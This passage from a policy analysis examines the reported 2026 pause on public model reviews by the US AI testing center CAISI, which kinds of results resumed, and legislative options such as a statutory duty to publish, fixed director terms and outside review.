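On 9 June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the June order. Cairncross was one of these officials, according to Gizmodo's summary. The instruction reportedly came amid concern that models such as Mythos could help people launch cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. CAISI was expected to continue testing internally. The Journal relied on unnamed sources, and the White House didn't address the pause in its published reply.

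Budd wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios about this on 26 June, although the Associated Press dates Congress's questions to August. He asked them to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible", because published findings help other researchers and had warned businesses about DeepSeek's security weaknesses.

On 3 August, five Democratic senators asked six senior officials which agencies evaluate models, what the center's role is, and whether independent experts can take part in the benchmarking (U.S. Senate, 2026). Ten days later, Khanna asked Lutnick to justify the block on publishing. He also asked why CAISI had removed information about its testing agreements from its website. Transformer says the removal happened in May.

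By the time these August letters went out, CAISI was publishing again. NIST lists the GLM-5.2 assessment and the joint work on Kimi K3, both from July, followed by the GLM-5.3 assessment, the incident-readiness practices and the draft on uplift. The Associated Press's statement in November that the center "has stopped publishing its research" is therefore too broad. The effect depends on the kind of result:

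| Kind of result | Latest public example | What happened after June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance on testing | Draft on uplift, November 2026 | Continued |
| Abilities of Chinese models | GLM-5.3 | Resumed in July |
| Censorship and propaganda in Chinese models | Kimi K2 Thinking | Missing from the latest assessments, according to Khanna |
| Full reports on American models | OpenAI's o1, December 2024 | None, but none had appeared for 18 months before the pause |

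The pause thus seems to have delayed reports on Chinese models by about a month at most. It may still apply to American models, but the public would see no difference. The Associated Press may also have been referring to a more recent lull, because NIST's list shows no model assessments after that of GLM-5.3.

Security concerns don't explain this pattern well. CAISI published exploit scores for GLM-5.2, although there is a case for withholding such results, because a report that one model is unusually good at building exploits could help an attacker choose a tool. The results that disappeared were figures on how often a model agrees with Communist Party talking points, which would be of little use to an attacker.

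The Kimi K3 assessment covered only cyber abilities. The reason may be innocent, since a small staff may have dropped the censorship tests to save time. CAISI also has some discretion, because the AI Action Plan calls for it to publish such evaluations "as appropriate". But the administration requested money to publish evaluations in its April budget request, so an explanation still seems due.

### Is closeness to the White House bad?

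Supporters of the new arrangement expect it to give the center more prominence and perhaps more money. They have a good argument that the center needs more influence, since its measurements are of limited use if they never reach the people making decisions. Before the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models in June, the center had apparently tested Fable 5, and Fall had reportedly been briefed on what it could do. According to Transformer, the testing and briefing seem to have had little effect on the decision, which came out of a struggle among people with access to the president.

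The British example also supports their case, since it shows that a testing body can be close to government leaders and still speak publicly. Jade Leung, the UK institute's chief technology officer, is also the prime minister's AI adviser, and its interim director came from Britain's communications intelligence agency, yet the institute continues to publish critical results.

The argument that moving the center to Kratsios's office would bring it more money is less convincing. The office has 33 positions and a budget of about $8 million, which is less than the center's, so it can't subsidize the center. The White House could press Congress for a larger budget whether or not the center moves.

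Critics told the Associated Press they worried that the administration might politicize decisions about cybersecurity or bioweapons, and that officials might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. There is no public evidence that anyone has changed a result. Withholding results is a more realistic danger than changing them, because it is easier to do and harder to detect. If the center tested a model on five dangerous tasks and the model did badly on four but very well on the fifth, an official could make it look safe by leaving out the fifth result, even though every published number would be accurate.

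In April 2026, members of the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) argued for more funding partly because NIST had been a "trusted and impartial leader" for over a century. NIST could lose that reputation if people believed, even wrongly, that the president's staff decided which results were published. The center's staff can brief the White House without giving it control over publication, and the arrangement would be much easier to defend if the administration kept briefings separate from publication decisions.

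### Ways to protect the center

More money would help, and Congress could easily guarantee it by giving the center "no less than" a set amount instead of "up to" that amount, which would stop NIST from moving the money elsewhere. The AI Security and Innovation Act would raise the center's funding only to $20 million, less than the administration has requested, because House rules kept the bill's sponsors from going above a ceiling set by the appropriations committee. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that with this sum the center could do much what it does now, "maybe a little bit better". The $100 million in the Great American AI Act would make a bigger difference, but the act would only authorize the money, and Congress would still have to appropriate it.

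No amount of funding would have prevented Burns's removal. Congress could give the director a fixed term, perhaps five years, so that the job doesn't change hands with every administration. Protecting the director from dismissal would be legally harder, because in 2020 the Supreme Court struck down such protection for the single director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. The center's director has far less power, so a court might treat the job differently, but Congress could not rely on that.

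A more modest law could let the president dismiss the director at any time but require 30 days' notice to Congress with written reasons. Inspectors general have a similar safeguard, but President Trump dismissed more than a dozen of them in January 2025 without giving the notice. The requirement would make a dismissal more embarrassing without reliably preventing it. It also wouldn't protect a director who resigns under pressure.

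A duty to publish would probably do more good for less money. The rule could give the center 90 days after finishing an evaluation to name the model, describe its methods and list everything it tested. The center would also have to publish the results unless a named official gave a written reason for withholding them, and that reason would expire after a year. Readers would then know that a fifth result existed even if they couldn't see it. The center could also register its tests before running them, as medical researchers do with trials. It already committed to its benchmarks in advance for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

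The law should let the center keep security holes confidential until the developer fixes them and withhold a model's name until its release, so that American developers stay willing to share unreleased models. The Associated Press contrasts AI testing with government crash tests, whose results are public. Carmakers can't avoid those tests by refusing to cooperate, because the government can buy the cars.

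New federal guidance is another reason to put the duty to publish in a statute. NIST says in its budget submission that it plans to follow this guidance, which bars using federal funds to publish research results unless a law specifically requires publication or an agency approves it in advance. The guidance seems aimed mainly at journal fees, but a clear legal duty would remove any doubt that publication is allowed.

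Outside review would help Congress check that the center was following these rules. The National Academies already assess NIST's laboratories, and a small panel with security clearances could do the same for the center. The panel could rerun a sample of tests and compare the full results with what the center published. It would need access to unpublished results, because reviewers who see only the public reports can't tell what is missing. Its members should also have no financial ties to the developers, which may be difficult to arrange because so many experts in the field work for them.

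Some lawmakers would rather move the center out of NIST. The AI Security and Innovation Act calls for a study of moving it to another Commerce office or making it a separate agency within the department. Members of Congress have also discussed moving it to the Departments of Energy, Defense or State. One argument for leaving Commerce is that the department exists to promote economic growth, which can conflict with safety testing. The Energy Department also has supercomputers and national security experience. But the center would lose its direct connection to NIST's standards work, and a move wouldn't protect it from the White House, because the heads of those departments answer to the president too.
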